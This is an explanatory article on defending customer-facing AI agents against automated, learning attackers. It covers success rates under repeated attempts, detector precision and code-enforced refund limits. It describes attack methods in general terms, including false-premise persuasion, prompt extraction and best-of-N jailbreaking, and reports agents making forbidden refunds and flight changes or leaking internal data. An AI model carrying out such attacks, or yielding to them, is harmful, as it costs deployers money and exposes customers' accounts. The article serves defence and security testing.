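# Defending customer-facing AI agents against automated attackers who run thousands of conversations

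## How an automated attack on a customer-facing agent works

A customer-facing AI agent is a program that talks with the public on a company's behalf and can act on people's requests. Companies use these agents for refunds, travel rebooking, billing disputes, account recovery and policy questions. The company that runs the agent and has to defend it is called the deployer. Anyone can open a conversation with the agent, and so can software, which can hold thousands of conversations a day. In an automated attack, a program opens one conversation after another, tries in each to get something the deployer's rules forbid, and changes its approach based on the replies. Most of what it tries is social engineering, the same kind of persuasion people have long used to get clerks to make exceptions.

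### What the agent consists of

The agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. The deployer adds written instructions (such as the returns policy and the rules on who may change a delivery address), access to company data such as order records, and a set of tools. A tool is a function in the company's software that performs a task such as looking up an order, issuing a refund, or replacing the email address on an account. The model calls a tool by generating a request in a fixed format, which ordinary code then carries out.

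*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test agent of this kind for a shop, with a policy in plain language, 33 tools and a database that changes as the tools run. The customer and the agent exchange only written messages. Customers can't see the policy, the tool calls or their results, so they have to infer why a request failed from the wording of the reply.

Customer-facing agents are worth attacking because they have tools. An attacker who persuades a shop's agent to call its refund tool gets money, rather than just the foolish statement an ordinary chatbot might produce. Zhang (2025) notes in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* that in many deployments the agent's reply can itself authorise a concession or trigger an account action. Zhang tested 100 attack scripts, covering ten kinds of customer service, on five widely used models and found airline support the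 easiest to exploit. Each test sent a single message to a model without working tools, so the results measure only how readily a model gives in to an attacker in its reply.

### The attacker's loop

A session is one conversation with the agent. An account is the identity the deployer uses to group a customer's sessions, typically a login with an email address and an order history. An attempt is one try at the attacker's goal and usually takes one session. A campaign is all the sessions that one attacker runs towards one goal, across any number of accounts.

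The attacker's program opens a session and tries an approach, usually a story that makes a forbidden request look reasonable. It reads the agent's answer and may press on for several turns. Then it scores the result. The agent may have granted the request, refused it, asked for a document or passed the conversation to a human. Even when no money has moved, some of these outcomes are more useful to the attacker than others. For example, if the agent says it refused because an approval is missing, the attacker learns that an approval step exists. The program revises its approach based on the score and opens another session, in which the agent typically has no memory of the last one. A second language model can do the writing, reading and scoring, so the loop needs no human attention.

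*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested this loop in an experiment. One language model attacked another, which had a job such as drafting replies to support tickets. The attacking model kept a record of its earlier messages, the replies and a score for each, while the defending model started afresh every time. The experiment was then repeated without the record and with everything else unchanged. Given up to 15 attempts per contest, the attacker won 13 of 36 contests with the record and none of 36 without it. Because the number of attempts was the same, the gap comes from learning rather than repetition. The samples are small, and the defending models had no real tools. Two of the 13 wins are also doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the gap is still wide without them. A real attacker would lack the experiment's scorer,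 but one seeking a refund can tell that an attempt worked when the money arrives.

Sessions in such a campaign can look much like honest ones. In one scenario from Hashemi Rad and colleagues, the attacker wants a refund paid onto a new gift card and sent to an outside email address without the approval the policy requires, while an honest customer wants the refund on a gift card already attached to the account. In the basic test, the failure rates of six models ranged from 28% to 48%. The attacker succeeded at most that often, because the failures also include cases where the agent resisted the forbidden request but then did not complete the permitted one. When the simulated customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation, the average failure rate rose from 39% to 56%. A session that starts with a legitimate request may therefore be more dangerous than one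 that starts with a suspicious demand.

### What attackers want

Attackers come to a customer-facing agent with several different goals:

- Unauthorised refunds, discounts or credits turn directly into money.
- Other customers' data, or control of their accounts, has a resale value.
- The agent's hidden instructions show an attacker which rules to work around.
- Free use of the model spares the attacker the price of an AI subscription, since a support agent may also write code on request.
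- Running up the bill hurts a deployer that pays for its model by usage.
- Copying the model means collecting enough of its answers to train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

An agent's hidden instructions are useful to an attacker mainly for planning further attacks. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, modelled users who exploit refund and cancellation rules for personal benefit. Their attacking system planned its persuasion around the agent's policy and outperformed generic methods such as emotional manipulation. An attacker who extracts the policy gains some of that advantage. OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover an agent's hidden text and to keep secrets out of it, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary of its latest risk list by the security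 vendor Invicti.

Pepper, the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle, provides a well-documented case of free use. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* recounts that developers noticed Pepper would answer programming questions, and one of them connected it to a coding tool so that others could use it without paying. Chipotle changed the product soon afterwards. One lawyer Gizmodo interviewed compared the free use to taking too many free samples, and another thought it had not meaningfully affected Chipotle's costs. Deliberate waste is more serious. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes it as "Denial of Wallet", in which the attacker generates so many operations that the deployer's usage charges become unsustainable. The same entry covers copying a model through its answers.

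Attacks aimed at free use, waste or copying depend on volume, because each session adds only a little to the total. A campaign for refunds, accounts or hidden instructions can succeed even if nearly every session yields nothing.

### Why one success among thousands matters

Suppose an agent wrongly grants a refund in one conversation out of 500. Among ordinary customers this is a small loss, because the refund goes to whoever happens to trigger the mistake, and few of them would know how to repeat it. An attacker runs 500 conversations on purpose to get that one refund. Each refusal costs the attacker a few cents, and every further attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

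The attacker can also reuse a successful approach. Jain and colleagues replayed each message sequence from 62 winning contests three times against the model it had originally succeeded against. The replays worked in 125 of 186 trials, or 67%. Against other models, the same sequences worked in 44 of 372 trials, or 12%. So a successful sequence is fairly specific to its target, but it often keeps working against that target until the deployer changes something.

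One working method can affect thousands of people, as happened at Instagram in 2026. Its owner, Meta, ran an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the tool sent password-reset links to email addresses that did not belong to the account, and anyone who received a link could take over the account if it lacked two-factor authentication. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions were by then circulating on the messaging service Telegram, and The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that stolen account names were on sale in the same channels.

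In its letter, Meta blames a bug in a separate piece of code, which failed to check the address, and says the AI tool worked as intended. Nobody has shown that a single automated campaign was responsible. Meta calls its Nebraska figure an upper bound because some owners may have reset their own passwords, so the count may also be too high. The case does show that the harm came from repetition, since one misdirected link would have led to only one customer's complaint.

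### How to measure a detector

To stop a campaign, a deployer has to distinguish attack sessions from genuine ones. The software that does this is called a monitor or detector. A stateless monitor judges each session alone, while a stateful monitor also uses earlier sessions, including those from other accounts. Earlier sessions help because one failed attempt may look no stranger than an insistent customer's messages, but 50 variations on the same story within an hour are very unusual.

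Jain and colleagues found some evidence that memory helps, although they gave the memory to the agent rather than to a separate monitor. An attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 contests against agents that forgot each attempt and in 17 of 54 against agents that remembered them. When the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, the count fell to 8. The agent in that experiment knew that all the attempts came from one party, but a deployer facing hundreds of accounts has to work that out first.

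Three measures describe how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of attack sessions that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine sessions that it wrongly flags; a deployer can also count this by customer. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that really are attacks. Precision is the figure that matters to whoever must decide what to do about a flag, and it depends on the traffic as well as on the detector:

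precision = (recall × attack sessions) ÷ (recall × attack sessions + false-positive rate × genuine sessions)

### The example retailer

An imaginary online shop, the example retailer, makes the arithmetic concrete. All its figures are inventions, with round values for easy calculation.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Genuine sessions per day | 20,000 |
| Attack sessions on the day of the attack | 5,000, from 500 accounts |
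| Share of attack sessions that succeed | 0.2% |
| Attacker's gain per success | $60 |
| Attacker's cost per session | $0.03 |
| Attacker's cost per new account | $0.50 |
| Retailer's cost per session | $0.10 |

The success rate is far below the failure rates that Hashemi Rad and colleagues measured, and represents an agent that resists attacks well. Even so, the attacker can expect ten successes that day, worth $600 in total, after spending $400 on sessions and accounts.

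If the retailer has a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, then on the day of the attack it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 attack sessions and 200 of the 20,000 genuine ones. Of those 4,700 flags, 96% are correct, so the retailer would rarely be wrong to act on one. The 500 attack sessions it misses would produce about one success in total if they succeed at the same rate as the rest. Their rate could be higher, because the attempts that look most like genuine requests may also be the ones that work.

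On another day the attacker runs only 20 sessions. The same detector flags 18 of them, but it still flags 200 genuine sessions because the number of genuine customers hasn't changed. Precision drops to 18 out of 218, or 8%. If the retailer blocked every flagged session, it would block about 11 genuine sessions for each attack session. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem: when the thing being detected is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. For half the flags to be correct on the quiet day, the retailer would need a false-positive rate of 0.09%, less than a tenth of its current rate.

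If the retailer sees 4,700 flags in a day, when an attack-free day brings about 200, it can conclude that a campaign is under way even if it remains unsure about any particular session. A total of 218 is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. An attacker can stay within that variation by running only 20 sessions a day, but at a success rate of 0.2% they would wait an average of 25 days for one $60 refund.

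## How the chance of success grows with repeated attempts

An agent that resists 998 of every 1,000 attempts will still fail against an attacker who makes enough attempts. The simplest way to estimate how many are needed is to treat each attempt as independent, with the same chance of success. Real campaigns differ from this estimate because some goals are much harder to reach than others, which slows attackers down, and because attackers learn between attempts, which speeds them up.

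### Independent attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if attempts do not affect one another, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The rest is the chance that at least one works:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the example retailer, where p is 0.2%, ten attempts give the attacker a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. About 350 attempts raise the chance to 50%, and about 1,500 raise it to 95%. With the 5,000 attempts made on the day of the attack, the attacker has roughly one chance in 22,000 of failing every time.

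If each attempt has a small, independent chance p of succeeding, an attacker has even odds of at least one success after about 0.7/p attempts and a 95% chance after about 3/p, so a deployer who halves p only doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs. A tester who sees no success in 100 attempts cannot conclude that p is zero, because even if p were 3%, all 100 attempts would fail about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.2%, the tester needs about 1,500 attempts without a success.

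The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that reach their goal. ASR@k counts an attack as successful if any of its first k attempts works. Most tests report ASR@1, the success rate for a single attempt.

### Targets that differ

The formula holds for one target, meaning one particular thing the attacker wants from the agent, such as a refund without a return or another customer's address. An agent usually presents many targets, and some are far better protected than others. Suppose that half of them have a p of 1% and half a p of 0.01%. The average is 0.505%, but putting that average into the formula gives badly wrong answers once the number of attempts is large:

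| Attempts per target | Share of targets reached | Forecast from the average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 100% |

After 1,000 attempts on each target, the attacker has succeeded against practically all the easy targets and about 10% of the hard ones. The easy targets account for nearly all of the average p, but each can add only one success to the total. The simple formula is right if the odds vary between the attacker's stories rather than between targets, because an attacker who picks a new story at random each time faces the average p on every attempt.

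Measured success rates flatten as predicted in the table. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A single p of 4.7% would give 38% with ten attempts, close to the measured rate, but 99% with 100, far above it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five malicious tasks that staff tried to make an agent carry out. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every task had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, the rate would have reached nearly 100% within six attempts.

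Anthropic's 2026 system card (a developer's published test report) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, 2.68% of attempts worked. If those successes had been spread evenly across the scenarios, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in nearly all of them, but in 13 of the 40, all 200 attempts failed.

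In the same tests, a defence looked more effective when measured by successful attempts than by breached scenarios. Anthropic added probes, which inspect incoming text for planted instructions. The share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 fell by 85%, to 0.39%, while the number of breached scenarios fell from 27 to 11. Gray Swan then ran a stronger attacker. The probes cut its success rate per attempt from 91% to 18%, but with 200 tries it still breached all 40 scenarios, as it had without the probes. Anthropic describes this test as deliberately permissive, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked, whereas a real attacker does not know the deployment and risks detection with each attempt. These are reasons to expect fewer successes in practice, but they don't make the per-attempt rate a better guide to whether a persistent attacker will get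 through.

### Forecasting a large campaign from a small test

Testing every target thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have looked for regularities that would let them extrapolate. An early one came from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce content that its developer forbids. Best-of-N resubmits the same forbidden request with random surface changes until one version works. Across many models, the success rate followed a power law:

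−log(ASR@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the attack. Once most targets have been compromised, the left-hand side is close to the share that have not, so under this law each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies that share by a constant factor, about one half when b = 0.3.

This was odd because the formula for independent attempts predicts a much faster, exponential decline. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using the Best-of-N data, which covered 159 harmful requests. The decline was exponential for each request, but the average fell more slowly because a few very hard requests made up a growing share of the remaining failures. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the number of requests with success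 probability near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for very small p. This also explains why one model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law. Every request broke that model within the attempt budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average decline.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They try each request n times, count the successes, and fit a Beta distribution to the requests' success probabilities. A Beta distribution is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. Only α matters for the forecast at a larger budget N:

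ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose the example retailer tests each target 100 times, at least one attempt succeeds against 40% of the targets, and the fit gives α = 0.3. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies the share of targets with no successful attack by 0.1^0.3, or about one half. That share drops from 60% to 30%, so the forecast ASR@1,000 is 70%.

Feng and colleagues checked their forecasts against real runs of 1,000 attempts, with three attack methods, two models and two ways of judging success. Forecasts based on 100 attempts per request were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N for N attempts, was off by an average of 12.04 points. Its forecasts are too low because it assigns zero chance of success to any request that failed in all 100 attempts. In one case the true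 rate was 93%, and the simpler method forecast 77% while the new one forecast 89%. Using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the new method's error only from 1.7 to 2.9 points, which is encouraging for a deployer with a short list of targets.

The attack that works best on the first attempt can fall behind over repeated attempts. In tests against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attack program on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the program. A deployer who tests only single attempts may therefore focus on defending against the wrong attack.

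Later work has found limits to this kind of forecast. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single Beta distribution did not fit, because some requests succeeded on nearly every draw while a long tail succeeded rarely or never in 100 attempts. Adding a separate group of requests with a success probability of zero did not fix the problem. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) made about 10,000 attempts on each of 400 prompts and found that the success rate did not follow a fixed power law. The late acceleration seen in earlier studies was consistent with using too few prompts, since the end of the curve depends on the few hardest ones. A deployer with a few dozen targets will meet that problem early. On this evidence, it is reasonable to forecast the success rate at ten times the tested number of attempts, but a forecast at a thousand times is guesswork.

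In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely the attacker's best message is to succeed, rather than the share of targets reached. They took sets of 100 to 1,000 messages and estimated the probability that each message would produce forbidden output. They then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 messages. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low in 34% of cases. In most experiments, they calculated the probabilities from the model's own output probabilities, which a deployer that rents its model may not be able to see. The messages came from a fixed generator that did not learn from replies.

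All these curves depend on counting successes correctly, and repetition magnifies counting errors. If an automated judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in 1,000 as a success, a target that never gives way has a 63% chance of appearing broken after 1,000 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a case in which testers repeatedly sent unchanged requests. The measured success rate was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. For many attack goals, a deployer can check success more reliably, for example by looking for a refund in the payment records.

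### Attackers that learn

The forecasts above all assume that the attacker does not improve during the campaign. Jain and colleagues built their benchmark, *Adaptive Adversaries*, to measure this improvement. It has 21 scenarios, each with a job for the defending model, a piece of text that the attacker controls, and an automatic check for success. In one scenario the defender drafts replies to support tickets, and in another it is a customer-service assistant with hidden instructions. As in the experiment described earlier, only the attacker remembers previous attempts. It can make up to 15 attempts, called rounds.

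Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Five contests for every pairing and scenario made 945 in all. The share that the attacker had won by each round was as follows:

| Rounds allowed | Opus defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini defending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
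| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Two of the three models would have had perfect scores in a single-attempt test. The success rates were still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computing costs.

The pattern of wins also suggests that attackers learned. They won three contests in round 1. At the same odds in every round, they would have won about 44 over 15 rounds, and differences between scenarios should have made the total lower. They won 108, including 32 in rounds 2 and 3, just after they first received feedback. The earlier experiment provides direct evidence of learning, because attackers won about a third of contests when they had a record of their attempts and none when they didn't. With only 36 contests in each condition, the true win rate without the record could be almost 10%, but the gap would still be wide.

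Giving the defender a memory cut the attackers' wins by almost half overall, but the benefit varied widely by scenario. When the defender had to extract action items from meeting notes, attackers won 13 of 18 contests against a defender without memory and 1 of 18 against one with it. When the defender had to protect a previous user's password, attackers' wins fell only from 13 to 11, and when it judged a conference paper, their wins stayed at 5.

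Changing the defender's instructions also helped in only some scenarios. The researchers added a paragraph telling it to distrust late additions that contradict the main text, and attackers' wins across six scenarios fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. Wins in two scenarios built on faked authority fell from 23 to zero, but the password scenario stayed at 18 wins out of 45.

Jain and colleagues also pooled the results of the three attackers. The pool contained 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct working inputs as the best single attacker found, but it drew on three times as many contests. The pooled totals equal the sum of the individual ones, which shows only that no two attackers wrote exactly the same working input. The number of scenarios broken into is more informative, and by that measure pooling clearly helped against only one defender, Gemini, where the pool broke into 12 scenarios and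 the best single attacker nine. Against GPT-5.4 the pool broke into nine instead of eight, and against Opus it broke into the same seven as the best attacker alone.

The replay trials described earlier showed that an attacker's odds improve greatly once they have a working sequence, although one replay could use up to 15 sessions. Replays against other models had a low average success rate, but the rate varied widely between pairs of models. Sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had worked on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A deployer can't assume that switching models will make an attacker start again.

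Some of this evidence is weak, because most combinations of scenario and models had only five contests, and the researchers chose some of the follow-up scenarios after seeing where the first results looked interesting. The defenders had no tools, so an attack counted as a success if the defender produced forbidden output. In the support-ticket scenario, where attackers won 30 of 45 contests, a referral code in a drafted reply counted even if the reply went back to the attacker. The newest models may resist these attacks better. The rise in the success rate between one round and 15 is better supported than any of the individual rates.

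### What each reply teaches

An attacker learns from the agent's replies, and the information in each reply can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A more predictable answer carries less. If an attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, learning only whether it succeeded yields about 0.02 bits on average. If the agent refuses because of one of eight rules, all equally likely as far as the attacker knows, and its reply names the rule, that reply carries three bits, about 150 times as much.

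Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, connected this quantity to the number of attempts an attacker needs. Let I be the information per reply about the property the attacker is trying to discover, and ε the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. Their formula for the minimum number of queries is

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

To limit the chance of failure to 5%, an attacker would need 4.3 bits of information. That would take about 43 queries at 0.1 bits per reply, or about 430 at 0.01 bits per reply.

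The formula cannot be right in general as a strict minimum. A reply that settled a yes-or-no question would carry one bit and leave no uncertainty, yet the formula would require at least five such replies. It is safer to read it as a rule of proportion, in which halving the information in each reply roughly doubles the number of queries needed. Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments on seven models support that reading. They tested attacks that extracted hidden instructions, jailbroke the model, or recovered text it had been trained to forget. For attacks that adapted to the replies, the number of queries rose almost exactly in inverse proportion to the information. Attacks that only paraphrased a starting prompt needed far more queries and showed no such relation, because they made no use of what the replies revealed.

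Attackers who saw only the answer text needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model had assigned to its words needed about 100, and those who saw the model's full written reasoning needed a few dozen. A customer-facing agent normally shows only its answers, which is the hardest of these cases for attackers. A deployer loses part of that advantage by displaying the agent's reasoning or returning a detailed explanation with every refusal.

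### Choosing how many attempts to test

The right k for a test is the number of attempts the attacker can make before money, limits or detection end the campaign. CAISI recommends testing over multiple attempts wherever an attacker can repeat an attack cheaply, which is true of nearly every public support agent. For the example retailer, k is 5,000, because the attacker has 500 accounts with ten sessions each. The deployer doesn't need to run 5,000 attempts on every target. A first test with 100 attempts on each of 40 targets takes 4,000 sessions and costs $400 at the retailer's ten cents a session. The method of Feng and colleagues can then extrapolate the result to as many as 1,000 attempts.

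That method assumes independent attempts, so the deployer also needs tests in which the attacker learns, and these should count whole campaigns. A deployer learns more about a real attack from 50 simulated campaigns of 100 attempts each, in which the attacking program keeps its notes between attempts and the agent starts each attempt afresh, than from 5,000 unconnected attempts. In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, while attacks tailored to that agent reached 81%.

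Results should stay separate for each target, because an average over a harmless target and an expensive one describes neither. The test also has to use the deployer's own agent, with its instructions and checks in place, because a model developer's published figures leave much of the risk unmeasured. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which every team built its defence around the same small model. The attackers' success rate within ten rounds differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defences. The stronger defences were about as helpful on ordinary requests as the weaker ones, so the gap can't be explained by some agents refusing everyone.

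With a per-target rate and a realistic k, the deployer can calculate how far it must lower either one to make success unlikely. The example retailer would need a p of about one in 100,000, some 200 times lower than its present 0.2%, to hold the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts to 5%. If p stays where it is, the retailer can reach the same 5% only by stopping the attacker after about 25 attempts.

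## Limiting what one conversation can obtain

A deployer can limit how much an attacker gains from each successful attack, as well as making success less likely. If an agent can pay out at most $60 per session, no attacker can get more than that from one session, however persuasive they are. The limit applies to every customer, so it works even when the deployer doesn't know which ones are attackers.

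### A refund request from start to finish

*trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests how well language models grade the work of agents, includes a refund procedure for an online shop. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm that the customer is eligible and refund exactly the authorised amount. If the customer is not eligible, the agent must pass the case on instead of paying. A deployer can have the model only propose a refund and have ordinary code decide whether to pay it, which is safer than leaving the whole procedure to the model.

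Suppose a customer of the example retailer writes that they have sent back a $45 lamp and want their money. The model generates a refund request with an order number, an amount and a destination. Code then checks the request against the shop's records:

- The customer has logged in, and the order belongs to that login. The code ignores any name or email address that appears only in the conversation.
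- The warehouse has received the lamp, and nobody has already refunded it.
- The returns policy covers the item and the date.
- The amount is no more than the customer paid.
- The money goes back to the original payment method.

If every check passes and the amount is below a set limit, the code issues the payment. Above the limit, it sends the request to a member of staff. That person should see the records as well as the model's summary, because an attacker's story may have shaped the summary.

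*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes such a check. A customer wanted $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard, and the model requested the refund. The code found that the card didn't match the order's payment history and blocked the request. The customer called this ridiculous but accepted a refund to the gift card originally used, and the second request went through. No model had to judge whether the customer's argument was convincing. Similar code can also catch repeated requests. In the design of *LEANGUARD* (2026), the decision can depend on earlier actions and on whether somebody has already attempted the same operation.

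These checks are fast. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured a median time of less than a millisecond per check with 32 agents running at once. Agents were also as successful with the checks as without them on 164 simulated airline and retail tasks. Mistakes in the code are a bigger concern. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a language model wrote the checking code from a customer-service policy, and the first version flagged 11.3% of correct actions in a set of airline tasks. After the model saw up to 16 flagged actions from other tasks and repaired the code, that rate fell to 1.4%. A deployer can do much the same with its own past requests before it lets the code block anything.

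### A policy that exists only in the instructions

The alternative is to write the rules into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. This can fail even without an attacker. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal. The instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal.

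*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* measured how much worse this gets when the customer is trying to break the rules. Its attacking system, CRAFT, has access to the agent's policy. One model picks out the relevant passages, another invents a false premise under which the request would be allowed, a third lists facts to withhold, and a fourth talks to the agent. The researchers ran CRAFT four times on each task in tau-break, a set of 20 airline and 30 retail tasks. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

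In the airline tasks, with GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, CRAFT succeeded on 70% of first attempts, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer who made the same request without a strategy. In one conversation, the attacker wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbade, and told the agent to assume that the booking allowed changes. The agent had already looked up the booking, but it replied that the ticket was not basic economy and changed the flight. Code that checked the fare class in the booking record would have blocked the change.

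The retail tasks had an even simpler rule, which required the agent to verify a customer's secret token before changing anything. The verification tool always reported a failure, so the agent should never have made a change. Within four attempts, CRAFT still got GPT-4o to make one in 6.7% of tasks and Qwen2.5 70B in 46.7%.

The researchers then tried three ways of strengthening the instructions. Averaged over five models, CRAFT's success rates in the airline tasks were as follows:

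| Change to the instructions | First attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 85% |
| State that the policy outranks the customer | 64% | 84% |
| Repeat the whole policy before each reply | 57% | 79% |
| Repeat only the relevant passages | 52% | 76% |

The best reminder cut the attack success rate by about a quarter on the first attempt but by only a tenth over four attempts. An attacker with thousands of attempts would probably erase most of the remaining benefit. The models tested are now old, and few real attackers can see the full policy. But Hashemi Rad and colleagues, whose attackers could not see the policy, also found that two existing defences reduced the average failure rate by only 8% to 9%.

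In Zhang's benchmark of profit-seeking customers, the risk varied widely between services. Two language models scored each agent's first reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. The success rate was about 56% for airline support, 28% for a hotel front desk, and 13% to 17% for a bank, a car dealer and a shopping hotline. It was 2% to 6% for a healthcare portal, a housing service and a second-hand marketplace. The rate varied less between the tested models, from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 after adjusting for the service and the judge. The ranking of services is rough because each had only about ten scripts, and some may have had weaker scripts than others.

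Zhang's instructions for the car dealer's agent permitted goodwill exceptions "only within caps", but they didn't state the caps, and no software enforced them. An attacker can persuade a model to ignore a cap that exists only in its instructions.

### Rules that code cannot check alone

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four banking agents on 107 fraud attempts, and the agents handled between 49% and 65% of them safely. The failures include thefts and cases that an agent passed to staff with a wrong reason. Ten of the tasks depended on one exact rule. For example, a cash-machine limit was $10 above the maximum, or a change of role was still inside a 48-hour waiting period. Code can check such rules by comparing two numbers, but other rules depend on facts that no database contains.

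Other tasks depended on what the caller had revealed earlier. For example, a caller admits that the money in an account is someone else's payroll, then asks for an ordinary transfer between two of their own accounts. Code that reads only the account records would approve the transfer, so a model has to detect the admission. The deployer can let the model flag requests for human review but not clear flags or skip checks. An attacker who fools the model then gets only what the code would have allowed anyway.

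A second model can also look for such problems. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes one that reads the whole conversation and blocks any action for which the agent has missed a required step. However, its designers assumed an honest user. An attacker's false claims could mislead a model that reads the conversation, so it can add to the checks in code but shouldn't replace them.

### Restricting what the agent can see and do

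Limits on access can protect data as well as money. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, attacked simulated voice agents for a bank, an IT support desk and a logistics company. In one version, the agent could read customer records directly. In the other, it could only send queries to a layer of software in between. The table gives the range of attack success rates across seven models:

| Attacker's goal | Direct access to records | Queries only |
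|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9–18% | 0% |
| Obtain private data | 14–28% | 0% |
| Gain extra powers | 6–28% | 3–15% |
| Plant false instructions or records | 4–19% | 7–15% |
| Waste the agent's time | 37–72% | 45–71% |

The zero success rates are plausible because of how the bank agent's functions work. One function checks a phone number and a security answer and returns a token, which the balance and transfer functions require. If the code rejects calls without a valid token, the model can't waive that requirement. Each model faced about 50 attempts per goal, so one model's true success rate could be up to 6% even with no observed successes, but all seven models had the same result.

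Restricting access helped much less against the other three goals. For instance, the bank agent had permission to request a higher credit limit for a customer, so an attacker only had to persuade it to do so. For actions like this, the deployer has to limit the amount or require a person's approval.

An agent is also less likely to leak information that it never receives. In one test from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent noted that it should not reveal the internal flags on a customer's profile, then listed them in its reply. The agent could have done its job if the software had returned only that the case needed review.

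### Permissions that failed

A check enforced in code can still fail if the code is faulty, as in the Instagram breach, which Meta blamed on a faulty address check outside its AI tool. Krebs on Security describes a video in which the attacker just asked the assistant to link a new address, and it sent a verification code there. Accounts with two-factor authentication were safe because they had a second, independent check.

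Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem and cancelled all outstanding links. By then the breach had affected an average of about 450 people a day, according to the Maine Attorney General's figures. A separate program could have checked every night whether the addresses that received links matched those on file. There should have been no mismatches, so even one could have triggered an alarm without Meta knowing anything about the attackers.

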